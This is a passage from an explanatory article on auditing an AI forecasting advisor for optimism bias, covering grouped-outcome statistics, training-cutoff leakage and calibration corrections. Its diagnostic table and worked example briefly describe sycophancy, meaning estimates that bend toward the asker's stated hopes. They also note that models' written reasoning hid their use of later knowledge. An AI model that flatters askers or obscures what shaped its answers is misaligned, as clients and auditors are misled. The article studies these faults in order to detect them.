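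The terms differ in how much they depend on luck. Both advisors judge the same projects, so the outcomes cancel when the auditor subtracts one advisor's error from the other's. The auditor can therefore estimate *c* and *d* from the advisors' answers alone, and an unexpected rise in rents that ruins half the projects would not change either estimate. But *c* and *d* only compare the advisors with each other. The auditor needs *a* and *b* to know how far either advisor is from the truth, and those depend heavily on the outcomes.

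*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgments, fitted a statistical model of this kind, with an interaction term. The choice of test item explained 6.6% of the variation in its results, and the choice of language model only 2.6%. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore learn more from adding projects than from adding advisors.

If the advisors judged different projects, one might look better just because its projects were easier to predict. ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, estimates each question's difficulty and adjusts the scores to account for it, as Forecasting Research's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains. Giving every advisor the same cases is simpler.

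### Shocks shared by many projects

The 165 cases needed to detect the ten-point error assumed independent outcomes. But projects in the same quarter face the same interest rates and energy prices, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (cases per group − 1) × correlation within groups

effective sample = number of cases / design effect

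*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests that contain many similar prompts. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the actual one.

Suppose the auditor's 165 good-times projects come from five quarters, 33 from each, and outcomes within a quarter have a correlation of 0.05. Shared shocks then typically move a quarter's success rate about ten points away from 70%. The design effect is 1 + 32 × 0.05 = 2.6, so the projects give only as much information as about 63 independent ones. The margin of error rises from seven points to 11, and the auditor can no longer reliably detect a ten-point error.

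Adding projects from the same five quarters won't solve this, because the effective sample can't exceed 5 / 0.05 = 100. Twenty quarters with 14 projects each would be enough. A single bad quarter gives an effective sample of at most 20, which is too small to reliably detect even the 25-point error, but four bad quarters with 13 projects each would be enough to detect it.

These figures are rough because nobody can estimate the correlation well from a few quarters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that standard corrections for grouped data understate uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in small grouped samples and recommend Bayesian models that represent the groups explicitly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, because an event such as COVID-19 affects almost every question at once.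 Including several regions also helps if some shocks are local.

Comparisons within the same period avoid much of the problem. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) studied trading systems that judge a remembered lesson by the returns of the decisions that used it. These judgments closely followed the market, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and were almost unrelated to what the lesson contributed. *MemTrial* instead compared decisions made on the same date with and without the lesson, which largely canceled out the market's movement. An auditor who wants to know whether a new instruction makes an advisor less optimistic should likewise test the old and new versions on the same projects.

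### When no slump follows the training cutoff

An advisor tested on an old slump probably doesn't remember what happened to a particular bakery, but it may remember that shops in general did badly that year.

The stated training cutoff isn't a reliable boundary. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it then gave the correct date of a meeting in mid-November. The model may have guessed, but they suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff or using only events after the model's release.

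Telling the advisor to ignore what it knows is not enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. They were more accurate on questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs, and telling them to use only earlier knowledge removed just 48% of that advantage. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

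The auditor still has several options:

- **Local slumps.** A region that has just lost its main employer can have bad conditions while the country as a whole is booming. If this happened after the cutoff, its projects can serve as the bad regime.
- **Altered cases.** The auditor can create a slump in invented cases, where there are no real outcomes to remember.
- **A dated record.** The auditor can store the advisor's estimates for current projects and score them after the next slump. This gives the best evidence but may take years.
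- **An old slump.** Any optimism that the auditor finds probably understates the true error, because the advisor may remember the outcomes.

Suppose memory moves each of the invented advisor's estimates 40% of the way towards the actual outcome. In bad conditions, the average estimate then falls from 65% to 55%, and the auditor measures an error of 15 points instead of 25.

The auditor can try to screen out remembered cases. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model to say whether it recognizes an event and, if so, to give details that could only come from memory. For small businesses, the auditor should also ask about the local economy at the time, since the advisor is more likely to remember that than the business itself.

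Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff doesn't measure memorization well. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four of them did significantly better on the older questions. Auditors usually take this pattern as a sign of memorization, but models legitimately know more about events close to their cutoff, so their accuracy can decline over time without any memorized answers.

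Zhang and Stadie suggest comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events. If both become less accurate at the same rate as events get more recent, memory is an unlikely cause. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, several of them before the slump of 2020. But each has only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reached 4 billion, which is still small. Such models may be too weak to show the same decline in accuracy as a leading model, and their own optimism is weak evidence of the advisor's.

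### Matching results to explanations

The table shows which explanation each pattern of results supports.

| Results | Explanation they support |
|---|---|
| Equal errors in good and bad conditions, on real and altered cases | Level error |
| Estimates move too little when conditions improve or worsen | Weak response |
| Estimates rise fully after good news but fall too little after bad news | Asymmetric response |
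| Estimates are too high in good conditions and too low in bad ones | Overreaction |
| Estimates of success and failure are both too high | Yes-saying |
| Estimates follow the asker's stated hopes | Sycophancy |
| The error disappears when the auditor adds recent facts | Missing evidence |
| All advisors err on the same quarters but not on altered cases | Shared bad luck or evidence that none of them had |
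| The error is much smaller in an old slump than in matching altered cases | Memory of the slump |

The invented advisor fits more than one row. It shows slight sycophancy and yes-saying, a level error and a weak response. To check for an asymmetric response, the auditor would also need altered cases that start from average conditions and then get better or worse, because comparing good conditions with bad ones can't show whether the advisor underestimates improvements or declines.

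### Choosing a correction

Medical statisticians often begin by shifting all of a model's predictions up or down, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest. No such shift would correct this advisor's predictions, because its error is 15 points larger in bad conditions than in good ones.

| Correction | Good conditions (70% warranted) | Bad conditions (40% warranted) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 65% |
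| Subtract 10 | 70% | 55% |
| Subtract 17.5 | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Subtract 25 | 55% | 40% |
| Subtract 10 in good conditions and 25 in bad | 70% | 40% |

An auditor who had seen only good times would subtract ten points. In the slump, a client might have a project that costs $100,000 and returns $200,000 if it succeeds. After the subtraction, the client would hear that the project has a 55% chance of success, just above the 50% needed to break even. The client would go ahead and lose $20,000 on average.

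Subtracting the mean error of 17.5 points removes most of the inaccuracy, but it can still make decisions worse. The earlier project returns $150,000 and needs a two-thirds chance of success. The advisor's uncorrected forecasts are 80% in good conditions and 65% in bad ones, so the client rightly accepts the project in good conditions and declines it in bad ones. After the subtraction, the forecast in good conditions falls to 62.5%, and the client declines a project that would have earned $5,000 on average.

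The auditor could remove the three points of error due to sycophancy by giving the advisor a neutral summary of each project, and the two points due to yes-saying by asking about both success and failure. Together, these changes would lower the estimates by five points in both conditions, leaving errors of +5 and +20.

The last row of the table applies a separate correction to each regime, which makes both averages right. Doubling every estimate and subtracting 90 points would also correct both averages, turning 80% into 70% and 65% into 40%. To choose between the two methods, the auditor has to know how the advisor judges differences between projects in the same regime.

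Suppose the advisor underestimates the effect of the economy but correctly judges the differences between projects. In good conditions, it gives strong projects 90% and weak ones 70%, when their real chances are 80% and 60%. Subtracting ten points corrects both estimates. Doubling each estimate and subtracting 90 leaves the strong projects at 90% and lowers the weak ones to 50%, so both are wrong by ten points. That formula only works if the advisor also underestimates the differences between projects. It can also give impossible answers, such as −10% for an estimate of 40%. Platt scaling avoids this by adjusting the odds instead.

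*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines both approaches. It applies Platt scaling to all forecasts and adds a separate correction for each source of questions. It also pulls these corrections towards zero, which limits the error when one is based on only a few cases. An auditor could use the same method with a correction for each regime instead of each source.

Correcting by regime has its own risk, because the auditor has to recognize the regime in time. If a slump has begun but the published figures still look good, the client hears 55% instead of 40%. If the auditor wrongly assumes a slump, the client hears 55% when the evidence supports 70%.

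A correction made for one advisor can harm another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose estimates were too close to 50%. Platt scaling corrected this by pushing them outwards, while changing the instructions mostly didn't help. But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied a fixed version of the same correction to a forecaster based on GPT-5.1, its Brier score got 1.7% worse. That correction would raise the invented advisor's 80% to about 92% and its 65% to about 75%, making it more optimistic. Averaging ten runs improved the GPT-5.1 forecaster's score by 6.6%, but averaging mainly removes noise, so the invented advisor's averages would still be 80% and 65%.

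Retraining the advisor on real outcomes changes more than its average forecast. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of an open model on about 7,000 resolved questions, each with a different scoring rule as the reward. All five became more accurate and better calibrated, but they differed in how much of the improvement came from less bias, better use of information or less noise. The events happened about equally often in training and in the test (27% and 28.5%), so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last if conditions changed. An advisor retrained only on projects from good times might learn to expect a 70% success rate in all conditions.

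The auditor should test any correction on projects from quarters not used to choose it, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the advisor. Wu, Cai and Wang's trading system follows a similar rule and relies on what it has learned only after those lessons have predicted results on new dates. If the auditor has no bad quarters to test on, the advisor can give the client two figures, such as 70% if conditions stay good and 40% if they turn bad, and explain that the second is less certain.
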